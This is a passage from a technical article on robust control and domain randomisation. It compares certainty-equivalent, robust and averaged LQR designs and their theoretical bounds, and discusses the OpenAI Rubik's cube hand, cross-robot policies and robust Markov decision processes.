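where d is the number of unknown entries and F̂ estimates the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter. Given enough data, G contains the true plant with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant 16 makes it a generous region. With one unknown and δ = 0.05, G extends 8.7 standard errors to either side of the estimate, whereas a textbook interval extends about two.

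Each design chooses the K that minimises a different quantity:

- Certainty equivalence: C(K, θ̂)
- Robust control: the maximum over θ in G of C(K, θ) − C*(θ)
- Domain randomisation: the average of C(K, θ) over θ drawn uniformly from G

Here C*(θ) is the lowest cost any gain can achieve on θ. Robust control usually minimises the worst cost itself. Fujinami and colleagues subtract C*(θ) to simplify their proofs, which means the controller has to limit how far its cost on each plant exceeds the optimum for that plant.

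The scalar example is x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the true a is 1.05, its estimate is 1.01, Q = 1 and R = 1000. This R penalizes control so heavily that the LQR controller designed for the estimate hardly acts. Its gain k is about −0.0425, so a + k is about 1.0075 on the true plant and the state slowly diverges.

Suppose the data had shown only that a lies in [0.96, 1.06]. The table gives the cost of each design for several true values of a, with noise of variance 1.

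| True a | Lowest possible cost | Certainty equivalence, k = −0.0425 | Domain randomisation, k = −0.082 | Robust, k = −0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| 1.01 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| 1.05 | 112.4 | infinite | 122.7 | 117.3 |
| 1.06 | 132.2 | infinite | 177.5 | 158.4 |

The averaged and robust gains are close, and both are about twice the certainty-equivalent gain. The averaged gain does slightly better on the easy plants and worse on the hard ones. Minimising the worst cost without subtracting C*(θ) would give a stronger gain of −0.124, which is the LQR gain for a = 1.06.

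A stabilising gain is also easy to find for much larger sets. When control is penalised heavily, the LQR for an unstable plant changes its growth factor from a to roughly 1/a. For a = 1.8 the gain is −1.245, and a + k runs from −0.945 to 0.555 as a goes from 0.3 to 1.8. Fujinami and colleagues show that for any subset of [0.3, 1.8], the LQR for its largest member keeps |a + k| below 0.97 throughout the subset. A gain with a finite worst case therefore exists, so the robust design stabilises every plant in the set.

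### Why certainty equivalence wins with enough data

In the same example, a smaller error in the estimate does very little harm:

| Estimate of a too low by | Cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% |
| 0.02 | 26% |
| 0.03 | 193% |
| 0.04 | infinite |

The LQR gain for the true plant minimizes that plant's cost, so a small error in the gain raises the cost in proportion to the square of the error. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in 2019 that, for LQR in general, the excess cost of certainty equivalence grows with the square of the model error, provided that error is small enough. The error of a least-squares estimate shrinks like 1/√N, so the excess cost shrinks like 1/N. Dean and colleagues' bound for their robust design shrinks only like 1/√N.

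The last two rows of the table show why "small enough" matters. The quadratic approximation is useless near the edge of stability, where a designer with little data may well be working.

### What the bounds prove

Fujinami and colleagues prove upper bounds on the excess cost of robust control and domain randomisation, and compare them with a known bound for certainty equivalence. Each bound has a leading term, which dominates once N is large, and a burn-in, the amount of data that suffices for the bound to apply. The table omits constants and the factors that all three bounds share.

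| Design | Leading term | Burn-in grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H F⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust control | d ‖H F⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomisation | tr(H F⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ τ¹⁶ |

F is the true Fisher information. H measures how sharply the cost on the true plant rises as the designer's model moves away from that plant, so H F⁻¹ is large when the data contain little information about a parameter that matters for control. P is the Riccati solution for the true plant, τ is the larger of 1 and ‖B‖, and r describes how much model error the plant tolerates. For any set of plants within distance r of the true one, the LQR for some member must stabilise the whole set.

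If H F⁻¹ is diagonal, the trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, while the term for robust control is d times the largest entry. The two are equal when every parameter contributes equally. If one parameter out of 18 causes all the loss, the robust bound is 18 times larger.

Fujinami and colleagues cite a lower bound by Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, which shows that no method can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor. So certainty equivalence and domain randomisation provably reach the best possible rate. Robust control also provably reaches 1/N, which is faster than the earlier 1/√N. Fujinami and colleagues' result for robust control is an upper bound, which doesn't rule out better performance, so it is a conjecture that robust control is slower than the other two by the factor in the table.

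The case for using domain randomisation when data are scarce also rests on conjecture. Fujinami and colleagues expect its burn-in to lie between those of the other two designs, but the burn-in they can prove is the longest of the three. They could not rule out that, over a wide region, the averaged controller does well on almost every plant but very badly on those close to the true one. Robust control avoids this gap in the proof because it limits the loss on every plant in G.

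None of these burn-in figures is a practical guide. In the scalar example ‖P‖ is 112, so its fourth power is about 160 million and its tenth about 3 × 10²⁰. A general theorem guarantees an r of only 2 × 10⁻¹³ for this plant, while the direct calculation with [0.3, 1.8] gives 0.75. The comparison still suggests that robust control needs less data on plants like this one, where a coarse estimate is enough to find a stabilising gain.

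The result for domain randomisation depends on a region that shrinks as data accumulate. With a fixed region, the bound contains a term that more data cannot remove. For example, if an engineer always randomises a over [1.00, 1.10], the averaged gain is −0.14 instead of the optimal −0.106, and the cost stays 6.6% above the minimum, even though the interval is centred on the true value. Shrinking the region to a point would remove this loss but turn the method into certainty equivalence, so Fujinami and colleagues chose the widest distribution that keeps the optimal rate.

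All of this assumes that the plant is linear and that G contains it. The theory does not address simulators that are wrong in other ways, though the paper notes that engineers value domain randomisation largely because it seems to tolerate them.

### How an average can forbid instability

C(K, θ) is infinite whenever K fails to stabilise θ. If K fails on a set of plants with positive probability, however small, the average cost is therefore infinite, and good performance on other plants cannot compensate. As long as some gain stabilises every plant in G, domain randomisation with this cost imposes practically the same stability requirement as robust control, and the two differ only in how they weigh performance.

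The strictness comes from the infinite horizon. If the true plant, with a = 1.05, starts at rest and the cost is averaged over only the first 20 steps, the destabilising gain of −0.0425 has a cost of 32 and the stabilising gain of −0.082 has a cost of 56. The diverging state has not had time to grow, while the stronger gain's control effort adds to the cost from the start. Over 100 steps, the cost is 249 for the destabilising gain and 104 for the stabilising one. A designer who trains on short episodes may therefore get an unstable controller that is optimal for those episodes.

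A cap on the cost has a similar effect. If no episode can cost more than L, plants that make up 1% of the distribution can add at most 0.01 L to the average. Leaving them unstable then gives a lower average cost if stabilizing them would add more than L/99 to the cost of each of the others. Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, also weakens the penalty for instability. With a discount factor γ per step, the cost stays finite as long as γ(a + k)² is below 1. A factor of 0.98 is low enough to keep the cost of the certainty-equivalent gain finite despite its instability.

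Even with the infinite-horizon cost, a computer can only average over a finite number of sampled plants, so a gain whose average cost over the samples is finite may still fail to stabilise plants between them. The algorithm in the comparison starts from the certainty-equivalent gain and follows the gradient of the summed cost, but it leaves out any sampled plant that the current gain does not stabilise, because an infinite cost has no gradient. Fujinami and colleagues have no proof that the algorithm converges, though it did in their tests when the steps were small.

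### The simulated comparison

Fujinami and colleagues tested the methods on the three-state system where Dean and colleagues had seen certainty equivalence fail in about a fifth of cases after 60 rollouts. They repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds for each amount of data and recorded the median excess cost. Domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control, and eventually as fast as certainty equivalence. These results agree with the theorems and the conjectures.

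The robust controller in this test was an approximation. Its designers drew 30 plants from the 18-dimensional ellipsoid and optimised for the worst of them. This approximation could explain some of the controller's slower progress, so the experiment is weak evidence that robust control itself is inefficient.

They also tested a nonlinear pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity. At every step the controller planned a sequence of torques over a finite horizon, either for the estimated pendulum alone or for the average over 15 sampled ones. Over 100 seeds, averaging did better with little data, and both methods later improved at the same rate. The test did not include a robust controller. The sampled pendulums came from a ball whose radius was 2 divided by the number of recorded trajectories. Statistical error normally shrinks only with the square root of that number, so with plenty of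 data the ball becomes much smaller than the likely error, and the two methods are bound to behave alike.

### How many sampled plants are enough

Optimising for the worst of a random sample is called the scenario approach. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi gave it a guarantee in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). Suppose that the design has n adjustable numbers and that each sampled plant imposes a convex constraint on them. If the number of samples N satisfies

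N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε) ln(2/ε)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the resulting design violates the constraint on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. For n = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, the three terms are 2,763, 20 and 10,597, so 13,380 samples are enough. A sharper bound that Campi and Simone Garatti proved two years later reduces this to about 3,260.

The formula does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters or the shape of their distribution. A plant with a thousand uncertain parameters needs no more samples than a plant with one, as long as the controller has the same number of adjustable values. However, the controller may fail on the remaining 1% of the distribution that produced the samples. If the real plant comes from a different distribution, the guarantee does not apply.

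Thirty samples give only a weak guarantee. The three-state plant has nine gains. Even if these were the only adjustable numbers, the sharper bound, at 95% confidence, would allow the controller to exceed its computed worst case on more than 40% of the ellipsoid.

Testing a finished controller takes far fewer samples than designing one with a guarantee. If a controller passes a test on 299 newly sampled plants, none of them used in its design, the binomial formula that Paccagnan and colleagues describe gives 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of the distribution.

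The convexity requirement is also restrictive in practice, because engineers usually meet it by requiring a common Lyapunov matrix P, which can rule out good controllers. The Pick-to-Learn procedure avoids this by designing for a small subset of the samples with a separate matrix for each, and its guarantee holds even if the solver doesn't find the best design. Paccagnan and colleagues tested it on two standard benchmarks, a model of several interconnected systems and one of a helicopter. They drew 10,000 plants in which each uncertain entry e ranged from e/s to es. As s grew, the method with a common P produced worse controllers and eventually found none, while Pick-to-Learn still produced good ones.

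### When gradient descent finds the best average

Fazel and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent finds the minimum of the LQR cost for a single plant, even though that cost is not a convex function of K. The excess cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, a property called gradient dominance, so the gradient is zero only at the optimum. The proof does not extend to the average cost over several plants, because it does not rule out the individual plants' gradients cancelling at a gain that isn't the best one.

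Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, recover the property for plants that are close together. They prove that gradient descent reaches the best average over a fixed sample if it starts from a gain that stabilises every sampled plant and costs at most eight times the optimum, and if no two plants in the distribution differ by more than

1/(500,000 τ tr(P)^5.5)

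For a scalar plant with *a* near 1.05 and *Q* = *R* = 1, the theorem allows a difference of about 10⁻⁷. A single static gain can stabilise any range of *a* values narrower than 2, so the theorem covers a tiny fraction of the cases where a solution exists.

A starting gain that stabilises every plant may be hard to find. Fujinami and colleagues obtain one by discount annealing. They multiply A and B by √γ, which is equivalent to discounting the cost, and choose γ small enough that K = 0 gives a finite cost. For a up to 1.8, for example, any γ below 0.31 works. They then improve K, raise γ until the cost of the new K has grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4, and repeat until γ reaches 1. They prove that this ends after a bounded number of rounds if the plants are as close together as the theorem requires.

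In practice the method works far outside its assumptions. On a linearised pendulum whose mass and length each varied by 25% in either direction, it converged for samples of 10, 20 and 500 plants over 100 seeds, and larger samples gave a lower average over the whole distribution. Fujinami and colleagues could make it fail only on collections of plants that no single gain can stabilise. A test on a real rotary pendulum also supports the method, since the averaged controller succeeded more often than the LQR designed from rough parameter estimates.

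They also replaced the average with

(1/t) log E[exp(t C(K, θ))]

which approaches the ordinary average as t goes to zero and the worst case as t goes to infinity. Gradient descent again converged for t = 1, without a proof. A designer could thus choose a compromise between domain randomisation and robust control by setting one number.

### Drawing new plants at every step

Robot-learning programs usually draw new simulators throughout training instead of keeping a fixed sample. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that this can work for LQR. The theorem again requires very similar plants, within about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of each other in the scalar case above, and a good starting gain that stabilises all of them. It also requires enough new plants per step to estimate the gradient accurately. Under these conditions,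 the cost comes within any chosen distance of the optimum with high probability, though further steps may then bring no more improvement.

One test of the method used a cart balancing a pole of unknown length, between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, with 1,000 trials of 10,000 steps. Both versions trained on eight plants at a time, but one kept drawing new plants, 80,000 in total, while the other used the same eight throughout. Fresh sampling took 40.5 seconds per run instead of 33.1, but it gave a lower average cost and much less variation between the final controllers. With eight fixed plants, the result depends heavily on which eight are used.

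### Growing the controller's memory

Some collections, such as the pair with a = ±1.1 discussed earlier, need a controller with memory. In their work on history-dependent policies, Fujinami and colleagues let the input depend on the last H states, starting with H = 1, and run discount annealing. If γ gets stuck below 1, they take this as a sign that the memory is too short, add one more past state and restart from zero gain.

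They prove convergence for any fixed memory length H, under the same kind of assumptions as for static gains. The proof allows less difference between plants as H grows, although a longer memory should let the controller handle more varied plants. They regard this as a weakness of the analysis. On a pendulum whose mass and length ranged from 0.5 to 5, the procedure found a common controller for ten sampled plants at H = 5.

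For the pair a = ±2, they compared this controller with a more general one that has adjustable internal states. The simpler controller also reached H = 5 and needed fewer iterations. They give the final costs as 5.1 and 21.8, but 5.1 can't be an ordinary average cost with Q = R = 1 and unit noise. A unit disturbance adds at least 1 to the cost immediately, 4 on average at the next step and 8 after that. No linear controller can therefore get below 13 on this pair, so the reported costs are useful only for ranking the two controllers.

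The procedure cannot detect when no linear controller will work. For example, none stabilises both x(t+1) = x(t) + 1.1 u(t) and x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.1 u(t), so the memory would keep growing on this pair.

### Policy iteration

Gradient descent needs small steps, because a large one can leave the region where all sampled plants are stable. Policy iteration, an older method for a single plant, alternates between computing the future cost under the current controller and choosing the controller that is best given that cost. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, extend it to several plants. For each plant j they compute the cost matrix Pⱼ and the covariance Sⱼ of the state under the current gain, and then solve

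Σⱼ [(R + Bⱼᵀ Pⱼ Bⱼ) K + Bⱼᵀ Pⱼ Aⱼ] Sⱼ = 0

for K, which is a linear equation. The controller moves part of the way towards the solution.

The factor Sⱼ gives more weight to plants whose state varies more, so the plants closest to instability have the most influence on the next gain. With R = 1000, a current gain of −0.1, and plants a = 0.96 and a = 1.06, the second plant gets 3.3 times the weight of the first, and the solution is −0.111.

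Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie assume a starting gain that stabilises every sampled plant. They prove that a short enough step keeps all of these plants stable and that, if the cost is smooth, each step lowers the average cost until the gradient vanishes. Their proof that the method reaches the best gain at a steady rate also assumes gradient dominance, which is known to hold only for very similar plants. In a test with 50 pendulums, policy iteration took a nearly straight path to the optimum from one starting gain. From another, close to the edge of stability, it moved away from the edge before heading towards the optimum.

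## Training a robot hand on randomised simulators

Engineers who train neural-network policies for robots vary their simulators far more widely than the convergence theorems for linear plants allow. The practice began with images, when Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variation in the simulator, real images may be just one more variation. In 2018 Peng and colleagues applied the idea to robot dynamics. Fujinami and colleagues point out that control theorists had already studied the same averaging problem under names such as "stochastic robust control".

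In the best-known example, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a real five-fingered hand.

### What the simulators varied

The plant is the hand together with the cube. Ordinary software works out which faces to turn, so the policy only has to turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. The simulated cube has 26 pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. Akkaya and colleagues matched it only roughly to a real cube and instead varied its properties and those of the hand, including friction, joint damping, tendon stiffness, slack in the motors, delays and sensor noise. The table gives four of the ranges at the end of training.

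| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Width of the cube | 49 to 66 mm |
| Mass of the cube | 36 to 158 g |
| Gravity | 6 to 14 m/s² |
| Time between control steps | 0.05 to 0.13 s |

A second network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. When it trained on images without randomisation, its orientation error was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

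### How the ranges grew

For an earlier task, turning a plain block, OpenAI had spent months choosing the ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomisation replaced this work with a procedure:

1. Start with every parameter fixed at its calibrated value.
2. In about half of the runs, set one randomly chosen parameter to the lower or upper end of its range and draw the others at random.
3. After 240 runs at the same end of a range, compute the average number of goals reached, out of a maximum of 50.
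4. If the average is at least 20, move that end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards.

Training therefore becomes harder only as the policy improves, an arrangement that researchers call a curriculum.

On the block task, Akkaya and colleagues compared this procedure with manually chosen ranges, giving each the same computing power and about 14 days of training. In simulation the two policies performed similarly, averaging 40.5 goals with automatic ranges and 42.5 with manual ones. On the real hand, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 goals and the one trained with manual ranges averaged 2.7. The manual ranges had suited an older version of the equipment. Even the original 2018 policy, which had averaged 18.8 goals, averaged only 4.0 when the team reran it on the modified hand.

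### Success rates on the real hand

The cube policy has about 14 million parameters and a memory, described below. It trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 29,440 processor cores, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Every test used the same random scramble, which takes 43 goals (26 quarter turns and 17 flips). The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent more than 128 seconds on one goal, or reached 50 goals. Half the scramble means 22 goals, including 15 quarter turns. Each row of the table comes from ten trials.

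| Policy | Face angles measured by | Average goals | Half the scramble | Whole scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Two successes in ten trials give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56%. The individual trial results are more informative. With sensors in the cube, the best policy reached 268 goals and failed at 8, a success rate of about 97% per goal. If failures were independent, it would reach 43 goals in a row in about 28% of trials.

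A newer robot hand is more reliable and was trained without randomised simulators. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINGR*, trained a policy on 435 turns that people demonstrated by remote control. It completed about 99% of 300 turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes, in 137 seconds on average. The task was easier, because the cube was a smaller 2×2×2 and the robot could put it on a table to change its grip.

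Akkaya and colleagues also tested the robot hand with disturbances absent from its training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips each time. They recorded no success rates, so it's unclear how much worse the hand performed.

### What the memory stores

The policy is recurrent, with 1,024 memory units whose values carry over from one step to the next. Its weights are fixed after training, so anything it then learns about a particular hand and cube must be stored in those units. Akkaya and colleagues proposed that the policy uses this memory to identify the plant as it runs, and they tested this in simulation.

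Across 10,000 trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. Erasing the policy's memory in the middle of a trial slowed the next flip, and the policy then sped up again. Changing the simulator's parameters had a similar effect but caused more failures. Disabling a joint caused a jump in failures, which then gradually became rarer.

The times come only from trials that reached 50 flips, so the hardest simulators dropping out cannot explain the speed-up. The decline in failures is weaker evidence, because a simulator in which the policy fails early contributes no later flips.

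The researchers also trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the policy's memory whether a simulator parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probe was no more accurate than chance. Within seconds its accuracy exceeded 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. After five seconds the memory held about 0.9 bits of information about the size, slightly less than the one bit needed to tell for certain whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. In the block task, policies trained on wider parameter ranges stored more information about the block's size.

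These results make it likely that the memory identifies the plant to some extent. They don't prove that the policy acts on the stored size, since a probe can also find information that has no effect on the fingers. Erasing the whole memory also removes other information, such as estimates of speed, which the policy needs because its inputs contain only positions and angles. But the policy could recover those estimates in a fraction of a second, whereas the speed-up takes several flips. A more direct test would alter only the stored size and check whether the fingers move as they would for a cube of that size.

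The real hand also seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a turn for a while, though nobody measured this. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory had lost information about flips because the cube had barely moved. This resembles the lack of excitation that Åström described in adaptive controllers.

### When a policy needs memory

Suppose a robot scores a point whenever it presses the correct one of two buttons, and the correct button differs between two simulators. A policy without memory can average at most half the possible points over the two, but one with memory can try a button, see the result and be right from then on. Memory is valuable when the best action depends on which plant the policy is controlling and the current measurement doesn't reveal that. It matters much less if one fixed rule works well for the whole set, as the gain −1.05 did for a in [0.3,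 1.8].

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, developed a theory of this. They assume that the simulator contains M possible plants, including the real one, and that training finds the policy with the best average return among those that may use memory. They bound the gap between this policy's return on the real plant and that of the best policy for that plant.

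Suppose some policy loses at most C on each of the M plants. The policy with the best average must then have an average loss of at most C. No loss can be negative, so that policy loses at most MC on any single plant. It remains to find a policy with a small C, such as one that experiments until it has identified the plant and then acts optimally.

If each pair of plants differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss over H steps grows only as a power of log H. Otherwise it grows roughly as √H, and in general no policy can do better. In both cases the loss per step tends to zero.

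The theory assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. This rules out irreversible mistakes such as dropping the cube. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. For continuous ranges, the bound on the loss is also divided by the probability that a random draw lands near the real plant. If "near" means within an interval a tenth as wide as the range for each of ten independent parameters, that probability is one in ten billion, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

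### Randomisation ranges and uncertainty sets

With both randomised simulators and classical uncertainty sets, the designer chooses what may vary. But the size of a classical set reflects what the designer knows about the plant, whereas automatic domain randomisation sets the ranges according to what the policy can handle. For example, a range of 6 to 14 m/s² for gravity reflects what the policy can handle, not uncertainty about gravity on Earth.

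There is also no proof that the policy works throughout a range. The ends tend to settle where the policy reaches 10 to 20 goals on average, well short of 50. Each test fixes only one parameter at an end of its range, so it provides little evidence about plants with several extreme values at once.

Optimising the average also allows failures. In linear control, one unstable plant can make the average cost infinite, but here dropping the cube loses 20 points and ends the run, while each goal earns 5. A policy can therefore raise its average score by failing on a few rare plants if this improves its performance enough on the others.

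### One policy for many machines

Recent systems use randomisation to cover differences between machines as well as uncertainty about a single machine. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers) and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each. They then trained one recurrent policy, with only 2,084 parameters, to imitate all the teachers without an input identifying which quadrotor it was flying.

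It flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. On one of them, its tracking error on a fast figure-eight course was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy trained specifically for that drone. In simulation, a linear formula applied to its memory predicted the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.95.

Eschmann and colleagues linked mass, size, inertia and thrust when sampling, so that each simulated quadrotor was physically plausible. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, did the same for walking robots. A real object's moments of inertia about its three axes cannot be 1, 1 and 3, for example, because none of the three can exceed the sum of the other two. Xue and colleagues vary a factor of the inertia matrix in a way that always gives a possible body. This keeps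 impossible plants out of the set, as Skogestad and colleagues recommended for the distillation column.

Xue and colleagues trained one policy on random variations of a humanoid template with 12 to 32 active joints. The policy then controlled seven real humanoids without retraining. In simulations of twelve humanoids, it reached about 85% of the performance of policies trained separately for each robot.

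*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) takes another approach and gives the policy a description of the robot's body instead of making it infer one. The paper reports ten one-minute trials on each of two four-legged robots, with no falls and tracking errors within about 10% of those of specialised policies. The trials all took place on flat indoor ground, and twenty trials without a fall are still consistent with a true fall rate of up to 14% per trial at 95% confidence. *PolyMorph* (2026) describes a single policy for robots with different numbers of legs, tested on two real four-legged robots that walked on four, three or two legs.

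Training sets for hands are smaller. The policy in *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) learned to grasp with four simulated hands and was tested on two unseen hands in simulation and three real combinations of arm and hand. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) trains one policy on 18 such combinations and holds back 6 for testing.

### Timid and untrainable policies

The main objection to wide ranges is that they make a policy too cautious. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its maximum braking could be anywhere from 5 to 20 m/s². To stop every such drone in time, a policy without memory must start braking 1.6 metres from the wall, although the most agile drone needs only 0.4 metres. Eschmann and colleagues make this argument against randomisation without adaptation. A policy with memory can infer the drone's agility from earlier manoeuvres and brake later when that is safe.

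Wider fixed ranges also made training take longer in the block task, and Akkaya and colleagues suspect that sufficiently wide ranges would make training from scratch impossible. Their automatic procedure learned much faster than training with fixed ranges. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) also uses a curriculum that widens the ranges as performance improves.

Zhao (2020), in *Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Tasks and Domains*, found that training on several simulators helps a policy cope with new conditions, but that combining the simulators' gradients can make learning unstable. Zhao instead computes an improved policy for each simulator, then moves the shared policy towards all of them. The separate teachers for quadrotors avoid the same difficulty. Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single recurrent policy directly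 by reinforcement learning, but saw no sign of convergence.

Another solution is to choose the ranges using real data. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two such methods. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of simulators until their trajectories match those of the real robot, while BayRn searches for the distribution that trains the policy with the highest reward on the real robot. Both require experiments on the robot, and ranges fitted closely to one machine may no longer suit it after a repair or modification.

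Randomising the wrong parameter may not help. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares three walking policies on uneven ground in a facility that imitates the Moon's surface. The robot coped with the terrain when using the policy trained on random slopes or the one trained without randomisation, but it sometimes fell when using the one trained on random friction.

### Real robots outside the simulated family

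No simulator reproduces a real robot exactly, so the assumption that the real plant is in the set is always false to some degree. Policies often work anyway. Eschmann and colleagues trained a policy only on rigid quadrotors with four identical propellers, yet it flew one with a flexible frame and another with mismatched propellers.

One reason is that the real plant only has to respond much like one of the simulated plants during the task. A quadrotor carrying water bottles behaves roughly like one with less thrust for its weight, even though no simulated quadrotor carried bottles.

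Performance can also decline gradually outside the training ranges. In training, the thrust-to-weight ratio never exceeded 5. In a different simulator, the same policy kept control of a drone with a ratio of about 12, but with a large error in height. Capping the drone's ratio at 5 restored excellent tracking.

Designers can also add disturbances that stand for errors they haven't identified. In each episode, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's commands with those of a network whose weights they had drawn at random:

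command = (1 − α) × policy + α × random network

Automatic randomisation adjusted α. The random network plays a role similar to Δ in multiplicative uncertainty, and α limits the size of the errors it introduces, as the weight W does for Δ. But training samples these errors at random, whereas the small-gain test covers the worst one. In the paper's simulations, random networks worked better than adversaries trained to make the policy fail.

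An accurate nominal model is still necessary. Akkaya and colleagues increased the average number of turns on a simplified cube from 4.8 to 14.3 by modelling the hand's tendons and joints more accurately. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot in 2018, and the policy transferred only after researchers improved the model of its motors and randomised the remaining uncertainty.

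Timing errors are especially troublesome. Some of the real quadrotors oscillated slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the policy relies too heavily on velocity to identify the drone, so a late measurement causes it to identify the drone incorrectly. Like the adaptive controllers Rohrs and colleagues tested, it had learned to interpret the plant's response without allowing for a lag missing from the model.

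## Worst-case reinforcement learning over sets of models

Domain randomisation can produce a policy that performs badly in a few rare simulators in exchange for a better average. A designer who can't accept that can train for the worst model in the set instead. The theory of this approach began with environments that have a finite number of states.

### Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities

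A Markov decision process, or MDP, is reinforcement learning's standard model of an environment. At each step the environment is in a state s and the policy chooses an action a. The next state s′ is random, with a probability p(s′) that depends only on s and a. The policy then receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A designer who knows all the probabilities can find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and computes the highest expected reward obtainable from each state.

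In practice the transition probabilities are estimates, and errors in them can badly degrade the policy. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) therefore replace each distribution with a set P(s, a) of possible distributions. In such a robust MDP, the value of a policy is its lowest expected reward over all the distributions the sets allow, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest value.

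Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 7. The first has the higher expected reward, 8. But if its probability of success could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, its expected reward could be as low as 6, so the robust policy chooses the second. More data can reverse the choice. After a little over 60 trials with an 80% success rate, the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is above 0.7, so the first action's worst-case expected reward exceeds 7 and the robust policy chooses it.

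For tasks with several steps, Iyengar proves a robust version of the Bellman equation, the recursion behind dynamic programming:

V_t(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′)]

Here V_t(s) is the worst-case reward still to come from state s at time t, and the sum runs over all next states. The only new part is the inner minimum, which is easy to compute for sets based on common statistical confidence regions. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) concluded that this kind of robustness requires practically no extra computing time.

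### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This gives the true worst case only if the choice of transition probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other, a property called rectangularity. Iyengar explains it as a game against an adversary who picks a distribution at each step without being limited by earlier picks.

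In practice, uncertainty at different steps often has a single shared cause. For example, the first step of a two-step task might succeed with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is fixed somewhere in [0.4, 0.6]. The chance of completing both is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case for each step separately, using p = 0.4 for the first and p = 0.6 for the second, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If success earns a reward of 1 and the alternative is a certain reward of 0.2, the robust policy chooses the alternative, even though the task is worth at least 0.24. The error compounds in longer tasks. With ten steps that alternate between these two probabilities, the computed worst case is 7.6 times too low.

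Rectangularity also means that a policy gains nothing from memory. Iyengar proves that the best policy needs only the current state and time, because past transitions give no information about the adversary's next choice. So in this model, a policy can't benefit from identifying its plant while controlling it, as the robot hand's policy seems to have done.

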